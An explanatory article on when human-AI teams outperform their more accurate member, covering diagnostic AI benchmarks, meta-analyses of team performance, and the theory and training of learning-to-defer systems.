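# When a more accurate AI should still defer to people: the conditions for human-AI complementarity

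## What it means for a team to beat its better member

Human-AI complementarity occurs when a person and an AI system together make more accurate decisions than either makes alone. The term comes from research by computer scientists and psychologists on AI-assisted decision-making. It applies most clearly to tasks with a right answer that someone can later check, such as which disease a patient has or whether a borrower will repay. The harder case is when the AI is already more accurate than the person. Handing some decisions to the person can still make the team more accurate than the AI alone, because someone who is less accurate overall may be right on some of the cases the AI gets wrong.

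Medicine offers a recent example of how wide the gap in accuracy can be. On October 22, 2026, Microsoft researchers published in *Science* a test of the MAI Diagnostic Orchestrator (MAI-DxO), a system in which several AI agents act as a simulated panel of doctors. The system first decides what to ask about the patient's history and what matters in the physical exam, then orders tests, and more if it needs them, revising its working diagnosis throughout (Lapid, 2026, *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor*). Earlier comparisons of AI with doctors mostly used multiple-choice questions, which include the relevant facts from the start.

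*Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that MAI-DxO reached the expected diagnosis 83% of the time on 304 complex cases from *The New England Journal of Medicine*. Physicians reached it 36% of the time with textbooks and online references, and 22% of the time without them. On a separate set of more typical emergency department cases, the system scored 80% and physicians scored 47%.

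These scores are all for the system alone or for individual physicians alone, not for a physician working with the system. The physicians were also generalists, and as Fox News' *Microsoft AI beats doctors in simulated diagnosis test* (2026) points out, the simulation did not compare the system with specialists working together on difficult cases. Microsoft demonstrated an *AI advantage*, meaning that the AI's average accuracy on the task is higher than the human's. These two averages cannot show how well a physician and MAI-DxO would do together.

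### Which baseline the team has to beat

Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, give a formal definition. Take a set of cases with known answers, and measure the error (the "loss") of the human, of the AI and of the team on that set. The team achieves complementarity if

team loss < min(human loss, AI loss).

If the loss is the share of wrong answers, complementarity means that the team is more accurate than either the human or the AI alone. Some papers call this *synergy*. *Augmentation* is a weaker condition that requires only that the team be more accurate than the human alone.

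Augmentation is easy to achieve when the AI is much better than the people it advises. Steyvers and Kumar (2023) note in *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* that many studies found people doing better with AI advice than without it mainly because the AI was better than the people. A participant in such a study could improve by copying the AI every time. Steyvers and Kumar ask why a human should then be involved at all, if no legal or ethical consideration requires one.

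Suppose, using invented numbers, that a physician from the 36% group used MAI-DxO and rose to 60%. That would be a large augmentation. But a hospital able to act on the system's diagnosis directly would have had 83%, so involving the physician would have meant 23 fewer correct diagnoses in every hundred. Where full automation is a real option, the baseline is the better member, because that is what the team replaces. The distinction matters in practice because the meta-analyses find that teams usually fall short of their better member.

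Full automation is not always an option. Ferrario and colleagues observe that the early work on complementarity set it aside and assumed that a human makes the final decision and remains accountable for it. If the law requires a judge to decide, the AI cannot decide alone, and augmentation becomes the practical test. Comparing the team with the AI alone is still useful, because it measures how much the requirement reduces accuracy.

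### What relative accuracy leaves out

Ferrario and colleagues also object to using complementarity as the standard for judging a team. It is a relative measure, so two poor members can satisfy it. If a human who is right 40% of the time and an AI that is right 45% of the time reach 50% together, they have achieved complementarity but are still wrong half the time. The standard is also all-or-nothing, so a gain of a tenth of a percentage point counts the same as a gain of ten points, however much extra deliberation, training and monitoring it required.

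An average can also hide worse results for some patients. A team could get 30 more cases right than the AI alone in a large group of patients, but 10 fewer in a small group. It would be 20 ahead overall, even though the small group would be worse off. Ferrario and colleagues list other things that an accuracy comparison does not measure, including accountability, legal compliance, the mental load on the person monitoring the AI, and robustness when the cases change.

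They propose keeping complementarity but giving it a smaller role. They draw on computational reliabilism, a theory in epistemology according to which a person is justified in accepting a computer-aided result when the process behind it is reliable, as judged by its track record and the practices around it. On this view, a history of complementarity is one piece of evidence that a patient or regulator is justified in accepting a given human-AI process. They also want researchers to aim for "efficient" complementarity, where the gain justifies the effort.

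The objection is a good one when deciding whether a team is worth having. A hospital might reasonably keep a physician who adds nothing to accuracy, because somebody has to answer for the diagnosis. It might also reasonably refuse a team that gains half a point in accuracy but exhausts its staff. But both decisions weigh accuracy against something else, and the hospital can't do that sensibly without knowing how many correct diagnoses the physician adds or removes.

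### Three ways to join two judgments

What it means for a team to beat its better member depends partly on how the human's and the AI's judgments are combined. In *deferral*, the AI, or a rule attached to it, hands some cases to a human, whose answer is final. The human spends time only on those cases and cannot change a correct AI answer to a wrong one in the rest. The simplest version is *confidence-based routing*, which some papers call hybridization. The AI's answer stands if its confidence is above a threshold, and otherwise the case goes to a person. In *learning to defer*, which is more elaborate, developers use data on how the human performs to train the system to decide, case by case, whether to answer or defer.

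A formula can also combine the two judgments, for instance by averaging the probabilities that the human and the AI each assign to a diagnosis. The human has to judge every case the formula covers, which takes a lot of time, but their opinion can then have a small influence on a case without deciding it.

With many decision aids for doctors, lenders and judges, by contrast, the human sees the AI's answer, mentally combines it with their own judgment, and has the final say. Replacing the AI's answer with a different one is called an *override*. Steyvers and Kumar say that people should ideally rely on the AI for problems where it is more accurate and on themselves for the rest, but they doubt that people can do this in general.

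When a human makes the final decision after seeing the AI's answer, the team may still fail to beat its better member. One way to find out why is to collect independent answers from the human and the AI, combine them by formula, and compare the result with the human's final decisions. If the formula beats both members and the human with the final say does not, the two sets of answers held enough information for a gain, but the human did not use it. It is also possible that no gain was available, because the human was much less accurate than the AI and made too many of the same mistakes. In that case, even good judgment about when to trust the AI would not help.

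### The four-cell table

We can determine whether a team has the potential to beat its better member by counting. Suppose a human and an AI each answer the same 1,000 cases independently, and someone later checks both sets of answers.

| | AI right | AI wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human right | 750 | 50 | 800 |
| Human wrong | 150 | 50 | 200 |
| Total | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |

The AI's accuracy is 90% and the human's is 80%. Both figures include the 750 cases that both get right, so these cancel when one subtracts:

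The AI's accuracy is the share of cases that both it and the human get right, plus the share that only the AI gets right. The human's accuracy is that same shared portion plus the share that only the human gets right. The shared portion cancels when we subtract one accuracy from the other, so the difference between them is the share of cases only the AI gets right minus the share only the human gets right.

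The difference in accuracy between the AI and the human equals the share of cases that only the AI gets right minus the share that only the human gets right. In the example, 90% − 80% = 15% − 5%. This holds for any pair and any set of cases. A more accurate AI therefore has the larger of these two shares, but there can still be cases that only the human gets right.

The 50 cases in that cell are the *human-only-correct cases*. When the AI is better on average, a team that chooses between the two answers can improve on the AI only by taking the human's answer in these cases. Both answers are right in 750 of the other cases, only the AI's is right in 150, and neither is right in the last 50. A rule that always picked a right answer when either partner had one would get 750 + 150 + 50 = 950 of the 1,000 cases right. This is the *accuracy ceiling*, which equals AI accuracy plus the share of human-only-correct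 cases, here 90% + 5% = 95%.

A real deferral rule will fall short of the ceiling and can easily do worse than the AI alone. If a team deferred 100 of the 1,000 cases to the human at random, it would on average gain 5 cases that only the human gets right and lose 15 that only the AI gets right, so its accuracy would drop from 90% to 89%. The deferred cases have to be ones where the human is likelier to be right than the AI, and the team has to choose them without knowing the answers. Ferrario and colleagues point out that complementarity is measured after the fact. Measuring it requires the true labels, and without those nobody can tell which cell a new patient belongs to.

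The ceiling applies only to teams that must end up with one of the two original answers, as in deferral. Ferrario and colleagues stress that an exchange between human and AI can produce an answer that neither gave at first. Two estimates of a quantity may err in opposite directions and have an average close to the truth. A doctor who reads the AI's wrong diagnosis may see why it is wrong and think of a third. Such a team can answer correctly on cases in the "neither right" cell, but it can also err on cases in the "both right" cell, which a deferral rule never does.

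### How often the two go wrong together

The averages alone leave the size of the human's cell wide open. Keep the AI at 90% and the human at 80%, and all of the following tables are possible:

| Only human right | Both right | Only AI right | Neither right | Accuracy ceiling | Error correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 800 | 100 | 100 | 90% | 0.67 |
| 50 | 750 | 150 | 50 | 95% | 0.25 |
| 80 | 720 | 180 | 20 | 98% | 0 |
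| 100 | 700 | 200 | 0 | 100% | −0.17 |

*Error correlation* is the degree to which the human and the AI make errors on the same cases. The last column gives it as an ordinary correlation coefficient between "the human is wrong" and "the AI is wrong". At zero, the human is right on 80% of the AI's 100 errors, the same rate as on all other cases. In the running example the human is right on only half of them, because the cases that are hard for the AI tend to be hard for the person too. This leaves the pair with 50 human-only-correct cases instead of 80. In the top row the human is wrong on every case the AI gets wrong, so deferring to the human cannot correct any of the AI's errors.

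The same arithmetic puts bounds on the Microsoft result. If 83% and 36% describe the same set of cases, the system is wrong on 17% of them, and the share that only a physician gets right could be anywhere from 0 to 17%. With uncorrelated errors, that share would be 36% of 17%, or about 6%, for an accuracy ceiling of 89%. The true share could well be lower, because these cases are unusual and confusing, and those the system gets wrong may also be hard for a generalist. Microsoft's next study could narrow the range. EconoTimes reports that patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston will interact with MAI-DxO while researchers compare its assessments with physicians' independent evaluations. Filling in the four cells requires two independent judgments on the same patients and a reliable final diagnosis.

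A deferral rule in use has no such table for the case at hand. It usually has the AI's stated confidence, which is informative only if it bears some relation to accuracy. A system is *calibrated* if its stated confidence matches its accuracy. If a calibrated system gives 200 answers with 70% confidence, about 140 of them are right. If only 100 are right, the system is overconfident at that level, and a threshold set at 70% will let through more errors than the people who chose it expect. Calibration describes only one partner's answers, unlike error correlation, which describes the two partners together. If the system is calibrated, we can expect about 60 of those 200 answers to be wrong, but how many of the 60 a person would get right depends on the person.

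## What the meta-analyses found

Few experiments report the case-by-case answers needed for a four-cell table, but many report the average performance of people alone, the AI alone, and the two together, which is enough to check for complementarity. A meta-analysis converts such results to a common scale and averages them, giving more weight to the more precise ones. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone did this in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (2024) for experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023.

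### How the 2024 analysis worked

A search of three research databases found 5,126 papers, of which 74 qualified. A paper had to present an original experiment in which people and an AI system worked together on a task. It had to report performance for the human alone, the AI alone and the team, which excluded papers that only compared people with and without AI help. It also had to report the number of participants and how much their scores varied, or enough information to calculate these figures. The 74 papers described 106 experiments, many of which had several conditions or several measures of performance, giving 370 results.

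To compare results as different as diagnostic accuracy and the quality of a written summary, Vaccaro and colleagues converted each one into an effect size known as Hedges' g:

g = J × (team average − baseline average) / standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how much scores vary between participants. J is a correction slightly below 1 that matters only in small samples. For complementarity, the baseline is the human or the AI alone, whichever does better, and for augmentation it is the human alone. If a team averages 70%, the AI alone averages 73%, and the standard deviation is 10 points, g is about −0.3. With a standard deviation of 5 points, the same gap would give −0.6, so g can't be read as percentage points. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

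The 370 effect sizes are not independent, because some come from the same experiment. An experiment might test four versions of an AI assistant against a single group of unassisted people, and if that group happened to do badly, all four versions would look good. To account for this, Vaccaro and colleagues used a three-level model, which separates chance variation in each result, differences between results from the same experiment, and differences between experiments. They also adjusted the margins of error for results that share participants.

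### The average and the split behind it

On average, teams did worse than their better member (g = −0.23, 95% CI −0.39 to −0.07) and better than the human alone (g = 0.64, 95% CI 0.53 to 0.74). If scores had a standard deviation of 10 points, the team would score about 2 points below its better member and 6 points above the human. The gap between teams and their better member hardly changed when Vaccaro and colleagues grouped results by paper instead of by experiment, removed outliers, or left out each paper in turn.

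| Results included | Effect sizes | Team against better member | Team against human alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 370 | −0.23 | 0.64 |
| AI better alone | 249 | −0.54 | 0.74 |
| Human better alone | 121 | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| Decision tasks | 336 | −0.27 | 0.65 |
| Creation tasks | 34 | 0.19 | 0.52 |
| Explanation shown | 142 | −0.25 | 0.62 |
| No explanation shown | 228 | −0.21 | 0.65 |
| AI confidence shown | 101 | −0.12 | 0.59 |
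| AI confidence not shown | 269 | −0.29 | 0.66 |

Results vary widely around the average. Among the 315 results that measured accuracy on decision tasks, the human-AI team outperformed the better of the two working alone in 140, or 44%. Vaccaro and colleagues estimate that nearly 98% of the variation in the complementarity results is not due to chance.

Teams did much worse than the AI alone when the AI was the better member (−0.54), but they beat both members when the human was better (0.46). The pooled figure of −0.23 therefore depends heavily on how often each member was better in the experiments. Weighting the two figures by the number of results behind them gives about −0.21, close to the pooled figure. If the human had been better in 249 results and the AI in 121, the same two figures would average about +0.13. Nobody chose these tasks to represent the decisions that hospitals or banks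 face, so −0.23 is a poor guide to what a particular hospital or bank should expect.

The gain in the human-better results is also less remarkable than it looks. It shows only that people who outperform an AI still do better with its advice than without it, since beating the better member here means beating the human alone. The table gives two figures for this gain, 0.46 and 0.40, because the estimates come from two different models. When Vaccaro and colleagues analyzed these 121 results separately, both figures were 0.39.

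### Hotel reviews and birds

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that the split arises because people who are better at a task overall may also be better at judging when to trust the AI. They illustrate this with two tasks from one study, in which people tried to spot fake hotel reviews or identify birds. The AI was 73% accurate on both tasks.

| Task | AI alone | Human alone | Team |
|---|---|---|---|
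| Fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Bird images | 73% | 81% | 90% |

The experiments behind these figures, reported in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (Cabrera, Perer and Hong, 2023), used a simulated AI whose errors the researchers chose in advance. Each participant judged 30 cases. The AI was right on 19 of 20 ordinary cases, but on only 3 of 10 cases from two difficult groups, such as pairs of similar woodpeckers. Its overall accuracy was therefore 73% (22 of 30), but the researchers told participants it was 90%. On the difficult cases, some participants also saw a warning that stated how often the AI got that kind of case right or confused those two kinds of bird.

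On the bird task, people and the AI together did better than either alone only when people saw the warnings. People could tell the woodpeckers apart without help, but did significantly worse when they saw the AI's answers without a warning. With the warning, they relied on their own judgment again.

The warnings did not make people more accurate on the difficult hotel reviews. Each review was either truthful or deceptive, so even someone who could not spot a fake could have reversed the AI's answer when told that it was usually wrong about that type of review. That would have got 7 of the 10 difficult cases right instead of 3, for a total of 26 out of 30, or 87%. The team's 69% therefore reflects a failure to use the warnings as well as a lack of skill.

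That skill was slight in any case. Guessing would get half the reviews right, so people who score 55% must get many of their answers right by luck. Some of those lucky answers will fall on cases that the AI gets wrong and count as human-only-correct, but no rule can identify those cases in advance.

Cabrera and colleagues ran a third task, classifying satellite images, that complicates the explanation. People were about 90% accurate alone, far better than the AI, but working with it made no significant difference to their accuracy, so being better than the AI did not guarantee a gain. These experiments had about 25 people in each group, so they illustrate the split but can't establish its cause.

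### Task type, explanations and feedback

Teams also did better at creating things than at making decisions. Vaccaro and colleagues counted a task as a decision if participants chose between set options or gave a number, and as creation if they gave an open-ended response, such as a summary or an image. The difference was statistically significant, although the gain for creation tasks (0.19) was not clearly above zero. The researchers suggest that creative work mixes parts that need human insight with routine parts that an AI can do.

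A simpler reason may be that the AI was usually the weaker member of the team on creation tasks, where the team was 1.07 ahead of the AI alone but only 0.52 ahead of the human alone. Part of the advantage of creation tasks could then reflect the same split by relative accuracy. The result also may not hold for current AI systems, which write far better than those of 2020 to 2023.

Showing people an explanation of the AI's answer, or the AI's confidence in it, made no significant difference to complementarity. This was surprising given how much research had gone into both. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend shifting attention to how tasks are divided and how well the human and the AI each perform alone.

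Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, think the typical experiment gave explanations little chance to work. They went back to all 74 studies and recorded whether participants could learn during the experiment. The typical study had one session, a median of 30 cases, no practice and no feedback on which answers were right. Only 10 of the 74 had conditions with such feedback. Without it, a participant has little way to learn which of the AI's explanations go with correct answers.

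Studies with feedback had somewhat better results than studies without it (0.12 against −0.17), but neither figure differed clearly from zero. The difference was larger where people also saw explanations, with estimates of 0.30 with feedback and −0.31 without it. Berger and colleagues report a Bayes factor of 21 for this difference, meaning that the data are 21 times more likely if feedback matters in these studies than if it does not. Where people saw no explanations, feedback made no detectable difference.

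The studies being compared differ in many other ways, and only 24 effect sizes combine feedback with explanations. A causal claim would require randomly assigning some participants to receive feedback and others not, and none of the 74 studies did this. Berger and colleagues acknowledge this, though the direction of the effect stayed the same when they accounted for each of the other study characteristics in turn.

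In three datasets that recorded participants' answers case by case, participants learned to follow a better-performing AI more closely where useful signals were available. That would reduce the loss, but to beat the AI, participants would also have to learn which of its answers to reject.

### Does picking the better baseline exaggerate the loss?

Researchers use measured scores to decide whether the human or the AI is better alone, and those scores are partly luck. The higher of two noisy scores tends to overstate true performance, so the team looks worse by comparison than it is.

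Suppose that people and an AI are both truly 75% accurate. The AI's score is exact, but the human average comes from 25 participants whose scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, which gives the average a standard error of 2 points. If these participants happen to average 77%, the baseline is 77%, but if they average 73%, the baseline is the AI's 75%. Chance can therefore raise the baseline but not lower it. Over many repetitions the baseline would average about 75.8%, so a team that was truly 75% accurate would seem to fall 0.8 points short of it, or g = −0.08.

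That is a third of the pooled loss, but the bias shrinks quickly as the gap between the members' performance grows. If the AI were truly 4 points better than the people, the baseline would be only about 0.02 points too high. In the AI-better results, the team was on average 0.74 ahead of the human and 0.54 behind the AI, so the human and the AI were roughly 1.3 standard deviations apart. With groups of 25, that is more than six standard errors. The bias could distort the result of a single experiment where the two are nearly tied, but it can't explain a loss of 0.54.

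*AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026) deals with the same uncertainty within one experiment on ordering stock. The human-AI team scored 0.534, against 0.484 for the better of the human and the AI. The researchers repeatedly resampled their participants to see how much the gain depended on who took part, and found a p-value of 0.0001. Using the higher baseline makes a gain harder to find, so that choice is no reason to doubt this one.

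No reviewer in Nature Human Behaviour's *Peer Review Information* for the 2024 paper mentioned this bias, but one objected more broadly to the baseline. The reviewer argued that on most tasks either the human or the AI is clearly better on average, and that researchers tend to study tasks AI does well, so teams will rarely beat the better of the two. People stay involved in bail decisions or radiology to catch rare but serious errors, which barely affect average accuracy. In reply, Vaccaro and colleagues pointed to experiments that had found complementarity and added a proposal for measures that weight errors by how serious they are.

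The objection about rare errors still applies to the meta-analysis itself, because an average of accuracy scores can't show whether a team avoided the worst mistakes. Another reviewer said that grouping the results hid important information, and asked for them to be separated by whether the human or the AI was better alone. In response, the meta-analysis gives separate estimates for the 249 and 121 results.

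### Later studies and the automated update

The loss seemed to disappear in the later years of the 2024 analysis. The pooled effect was −0.56 for papers from 2020, −0.47 for 2021, 0.01 for 2022 and 0.11 for the first half of 2023. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, point out that the analysis shows no overall effect for 2022–23.

Between 2020 and 2022, human-AI teams' lead over the human alone barely changed, going from 0.64 to 0.58, while their result against the AI alone rose from −0.21 to 0.82. The more likely explanation is that later experiments used AI systems that were weaker relative to their participants, though Vaccaro and colleagues see a possible sign that researchers were designing better teams.

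The improvement did not continue in research on generative AI. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, October 2026) is a meta-analysis that AI agents carry out and update as new papers appear. It covers only experiments with generative AI and shares almost no studies with the earlier meta-analysis. The October run included 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers. Human-AI teams again outperformed humans alone (g = 0.53).

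This meta-analysis did not require papers to report how the AI performed alone, and most didn't. Only 171 of the 1,955 effect sizes, from 54 experiments, allow a test of complementarity. In those, teams performed worse than the better of the human or the AI alone, with an average effect of −0.35 (confidence interval −0.52 to −0.18). Excluding eight outlying experiments reduced the loss to 0.20. The researchers acknowledge that experiments that measure the AI alone may differ from those that don't, so the 171 effect sizes may not represent the rest.

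The agents screened 15,495 records by title and abstract and kept 2,403. They then read those papers in full and extracted the numbers from the 420 that qualified. The researchers checked 30 papers at each stage themselves. They also had a Claude model audit separate samples of 30, because the agents ran on OpenAI's models. Its judgments matched 90% of the agents' screening decisions and 83% of their decisions after a full reading. It found no errors in the extracted means, standard deviations or sample sizes it checked.

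A sample of 30 is so small that finding no errors in it is compatible with errors in as many as one paper in ten. Missed papers are even harder to detect. If the screening agent had wrongly rejected one in fifty of the records it threw out, about 260 would be missing, and a random sample of 30 rejected records would more likely than not contain none of them. The auditing model could also make the same mistakes as the agents it checks. Vaccaro and colleagues describe their audit as a sanity check and call for larger, independent ones. The 2024 analysis reached a similar result with human reviewers and different studies, which makes the main result more credible than the audit alone would.

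### What follows for deferral

The loss of 0.54 may partly reflect who made the final decision, so it is not strong evidence against involving a less accurate human. In more than 95% of the systems in the 2024 analysis, the human received the AI's input and then made the final decision. When the AI was better, this meant that the less accurate member almost always decided, and could replace a right answer with a wrong one on any case. When the human was better, the more accurate member decided and could still get some use from a less accurate adviser. The experiments can't separate the effect of the AI being better from the effect of letting the less accurate member decide.

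Hardly any of this research has tested deferral, which would limit the human to selected cases. Berger and colleagues recorded how people received the AI's advice in all 370 results. In 236, people could see the AI's answer while deciding, and in another 114 they answered first and could then revise. In only two, the system acted on its own answer unless a person vetoed it.

Three of the 106 experiments divided the work between human and AI in advance, and they contributed four effect sizes. The average was positive, at 0.22, but with a confidence interval from −0.42 to 0.87 it could easily be zero or negative. The three went as follows:

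| Experiment | Division of labor | Human alone | AI alone | Team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | Therapists give feedback on a patient's features, then the AI makes the assessment | 75% | 87% | 93% |
| Hemmer and colleagues | The AI classifies some images and hands the rest to a person | 67% | 75% | 84% |
| Lai and colleagues | The AI drafts a summary, then a person edits it | 5.8 out of 7 | 4.7 out of 7 | 5.5 out of 7 |

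Only Hemmer and colleagues tested deferral. In both their experiment and Lee's, the AI was better alone, the human did not have the final say on every case, and the team did better than either the human or the AI alone. That is the opposite of the usual result when the AI is better. Two experiments are far too few to settle the matter, but they show that a less accurate human can improve on the AI's results when the human does not have the final say on every case. Vaccaro says in MIT Sloan's *Humans and AI* (2024) that some tasks can be better left entirely to people and others entirely to AI.

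The 2026 update found a similar pattern. Teams did better relative to their better member when the human and the AI handled different parts of a task (p = 0.031). However, the researchers tested many study characteristics without correcting for the number of tests. If ten independent characteristics had no effect, there would still be a 40% chance that at least one would pass the usual 5% threshold. Tasks that divide neatly may also be easier for teams in other ways. And dividing a task into parts, such as having the AI gather evidence and a doctor make the diagnosis, is different from dividing the cases between them.

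Evidence from medicine is less encouraging about handing work between clinicians and AI. According to *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment*, a meta-analysis of 52 health-care studies by Liu and colleagues found that human-AI teams outperformed both the clinician alone and the AI alone less often than expected. Clinicians who considered the AI's output alongside their own assessment did better than teams in which one member handed work to the other in sequence. But the sequential teams may not have limited handovers to cases the recipient was more likely to get right.

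## The rule for handing a case to a less accurate human

The theory of deferral is older than the experiments on it and began with the *reject option*, which lets a pattern-recognition system, such as one that reads printed characters, decline to answer when it is too likely to be wrong. Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) gave the best rule for rejecting cases and described how the error rate changes as the system rejects more of them.

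Suppose a wrong answer carries a loss of 1 and declining to answer carries a loss of c. If the system's best answer has probability p of being right, giving it carries an expected loss of 1 − p, so the system should answer only when p is above 1 − c. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) uses c = 0.2 as an example. The system then answers only when it is more than 80% likely to be right, so probabilities of 88% and 96% lead to the same decision. When some mistakes are more serious than others, the rule in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) is to decline whenever the expected loss of the best available answer exceeds the loss from declining.

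The cost c stands for whatever happens after the system declines. Cortes, DeSalvo and Mohri (2016), in *Learning with Rejection*, mention additional medical tests, or transferring a caller from an automated phone line to a customer representative. A single number assigns the same cost to every rejected case, so it poorly describes a less accurate human, who may be very good at some of those cases and very bad at others.

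Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, replaced the fixed cost with the human's own loss on each case, and called the result learning to defer:

Reject option: total loss = AI's loss on the cases it keeps + c for every case it rejects

Learning to defer: total loss = AI's loss on the cases it keeps + human's loss on the cases it defers

They proved that the reject option is the special case in which the human's loss is the same on every input. To illustrate the difference, they describe a system that detects melanoma but is often wrong about melanomas without pigment. Under the reject option, it would pass all the doubtful ones to a doctor. But if the doctor is even worse at recognizing them, the system should answer despite its uncertainty. For an illness the doctor knows well, it should defer more readily than its uncertainty alone would suggest.

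Madras and colleagues tested the idea on records of criminal defendants and of patients, with a second computer model playing the human. In one version they gave this simulated human extra information but reversed its predictions for one group (younger defendants, or male patients) 30% of the time, leaving it less accurate overall than the AI. The best deferring systems still beat both the AI and the simulated human, because they deferred more often on the group where the simulated human was reliable. A system trained with a fixed rejection cost was less accurate at every deferral rate.

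However, the test favored the simulated human. The extra information was whether each defendant had gone on to commit a violent crime, and the task was to predict whether the defendant would reoffend, so the simulated human already knew the answer for every violent reoffender. The experiment shows that the method can find a less accurate partner's strengths if there are any, but not that real judges have such strengths.

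### The optimal rule and its gain

Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, split the system into a classifier, which answers, and a rejector, which determines who answers. If all errors count equally, the loss of the whole system is its error rate:

system loss = P(AI keeps the case and is wrong) + P(AI defers the case and the human is wrong)

Let x stand for everything the system can observe about a case. Write a(x) for the chance that the AI's best answer is right on cases that look like x, and h(x) for the chance that the human is right on them. The human may also know things that are not in x, and h(x) includes any benefit from that knowledge. Keeping such a case costs 1 − a(x) in expected errors and deferring it costs 1 − h(x). Each kind of case can be settled separately, so the optimal rule is:

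defer when h(x) > a(x)

If the two are equal, either choice gives the same accuracy.

The gain over the AI alone follows directly. Under the optimal rule, the team's accuracy on cases that look like x is whichever of a(x) and h(x) is larger. Subtracting the AI's own accuracy leaves h(x) − a(x) where the human is ahead and zero everywhere else. Averaged over all cases:

gain = average of max(0, h(x) − a(x))

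The gain from deferring is the human's lead in accuracy over the AI on each kind of case, counted only where that lead is positive. The human's average accuracy isn't in the formula, so a human who is 30 points behind the AI overall can still add something if they are more accurate on some recognizable kind of case. The gain can't take the team past the accuracy ceiling, and it usually leaves the team well short of it, because the human gets some deferred cases wrong that the AI would have got right.

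Because human time is expensive, Mozannar and Sontag allow for a cost per deferral. If each deferral costs a fraction c of what a wrong answer costs, the system should defer only when the human's lead, h(x) − a(x), exceeds c. The net gain is then the average of max(0, h(x) − a(x) − c). *Who Should Predict?* (Mozannar, Lang and colleagues, 2023) also considers a fixed limit on the share of cases that the AI may defer. With such a limit and no other cost, the system should defer the cases where the human's lead is largest, until it reaches the limit or no cases remain where the human is more accurate.

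### Two humans with the same average

Return to the AI that gets 900 of 1,000 cases right and the human who gets 800 right. Suppose the system can tell 800 easy cases from 200 hard ones, and compare two humans with the same overall accuracy:

| | AI | First human | Second human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right on 800 easy cases | 768 (96%) | 656 (82%) | 680 (85%) |
| Right on 200 hard cases | 132 (66%) | 144 (72%) | 120 (60%) |
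| Right on all 1,000 | 900 (90%) | 800 (80%) | 800 (80%) |
| Team, if the hard cases go to the human | | 912 (91.2%) | 888 (88.8%) |

The first human is 6 points more accurate than the AI on a fifth of the cases, so the formula gives a gain of 0.2 × 6 = 1.2 points. The second human is less accurate than the AI on both kinds of case, so the optimal rule never defers to them, and a team that sends them the hard cases does worse than the AI alone. The AI is the same in both teams and equally unsure about the hard cases.

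Even with the first human, the gain is modest for the effort. The human judges 200 cases to add 12 right answers, so deferral is worthwhile only if preventing one wrong answer justifies having the human judge about 17 cases. The 12 is also a net figure. In the earlier four-cell table, only the human was right in 50 cases. One way to divide the table between easy and hard cases puts 40 of those among the hard ones, along with 28 that only the AI gets right. With that split, the human would correct 40 of the AI's errors and introduce 28 new ones.

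The second human adds nothing when the system sorts cases coarsely, but may help if it can sort them more finely. Suppose 50 of the hard cases share a feature the system can detect, and the second human gets 40 of them right while the AI gets 33. Deferring only those 50 adds 7 right answers, for a total of 907, or 90.7%.

### Learning the rule from past answers

Developers have to estimate a(x) and h(x) from past cases. Each record needs the case, the right answer and a human's answer. The right answer should come from a better source than the human whose skill the developers are measuring. For chest X-rays, Mozannar and colleagues suggest that the right answer could come from a consensus of three or more radiologists, and the human answer from a single radiologist outside that group.

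The obvious method is to train an AI to be as accurate as possible, train a second model to predict when the human will be right, and compare their probabilities on each new case. Mozannar and Sontag instead train one network to do both jobs. If the task has K possible answers, the network has K + 1 outputs, and the extra output means "defer."

Such a network can't easily learn by minimizing its error count directly. A small adjustment to the network usually changes none of its answers, so the error count gives no indication of which adjustments help. Developers therefore minimize a *surrogate loss*, a smooth function that stands in for the error count. Mozannar and Sontag use:

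surrogate loss = −log(p for the right answer) − [1 if the human was right, otherwise 0] × log(p for "defer")

Here the p's are the shares the network gives to its K + 1 outputs, and they add up to 1. The second term is zero when the human was wrong, so the network trains as an ordinary classifier. When the human was right, giving a larger share to "defer" also lowers the loss.

This loss is lowest when the network gives each answer a share equal to its probability divided by 1 + h(x), and gives "defer" a share of h(x) / (1 + h(x)). All the shares have the same denominator, so "defer" has the largest share exactly when the human is more likely to be right than the AI's best answer. Suppose the AI is 66% sure that the answer to a yes-or-no question is "yes," and the human is right 72% of the time. The shares are 38% for "yes," 20% for "no" and 42% for "defer," so the system defers. A surrogate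 loss is called *consistent* if minimizing it always gives the optimal decisions. This guarantee assumes a network flexible enough to reach the minimum and enough data to find it.

Madras and colleagues had used a different loss, based on a *mixture of experts*. This loss weights the AI's loss by the probability of keeping the case and the human's loss by the probability of deferring it. Mozannar and Sontag extended it to tasks with more than two answers, measuring the AI by its log loss (the negative log of the probability it assigned to the right answer) and the human by their error rate. When they trained an image classifier with this loss, the system learned never to defer.

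The failure came from the training data. A large network can fit its training images almost perfectly, so its log loss on them falls toward zero while the human's error rate on them stays the same. The AI therefore looked better than the human on every training image, and deferring never seemed worthwhile, although the network still made mistakes on new images.

Measuring the two partners on different scales can also cause the opposite error. Suppose the AI gives its two possible answers probabilities of 66% and 34%, and these are accurate. Its average log loss is about 0.64, while a human who guesses at random has an error rate of 0.5. A rule that picks the lower number would choose the human, even though the AI is right 66% of the time.

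### The CIFAR tests

Mozannar and Sontag's main tests, from 2020, used simulated experts on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Each expert recognized the first k classes perfectly and guessed at random on the rest. An expert with k = 5 is right on only 55% of images, compared with 90.5% for the benchmark network, but it is always right on the half that belong to the classes it knows. Averaged over different values of k, teams trained with the new loss were about 1 percentage point more accurate than teams built with the two-model method. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the advantage was 1.6 points for experts who knew between 30 and 90 classes.

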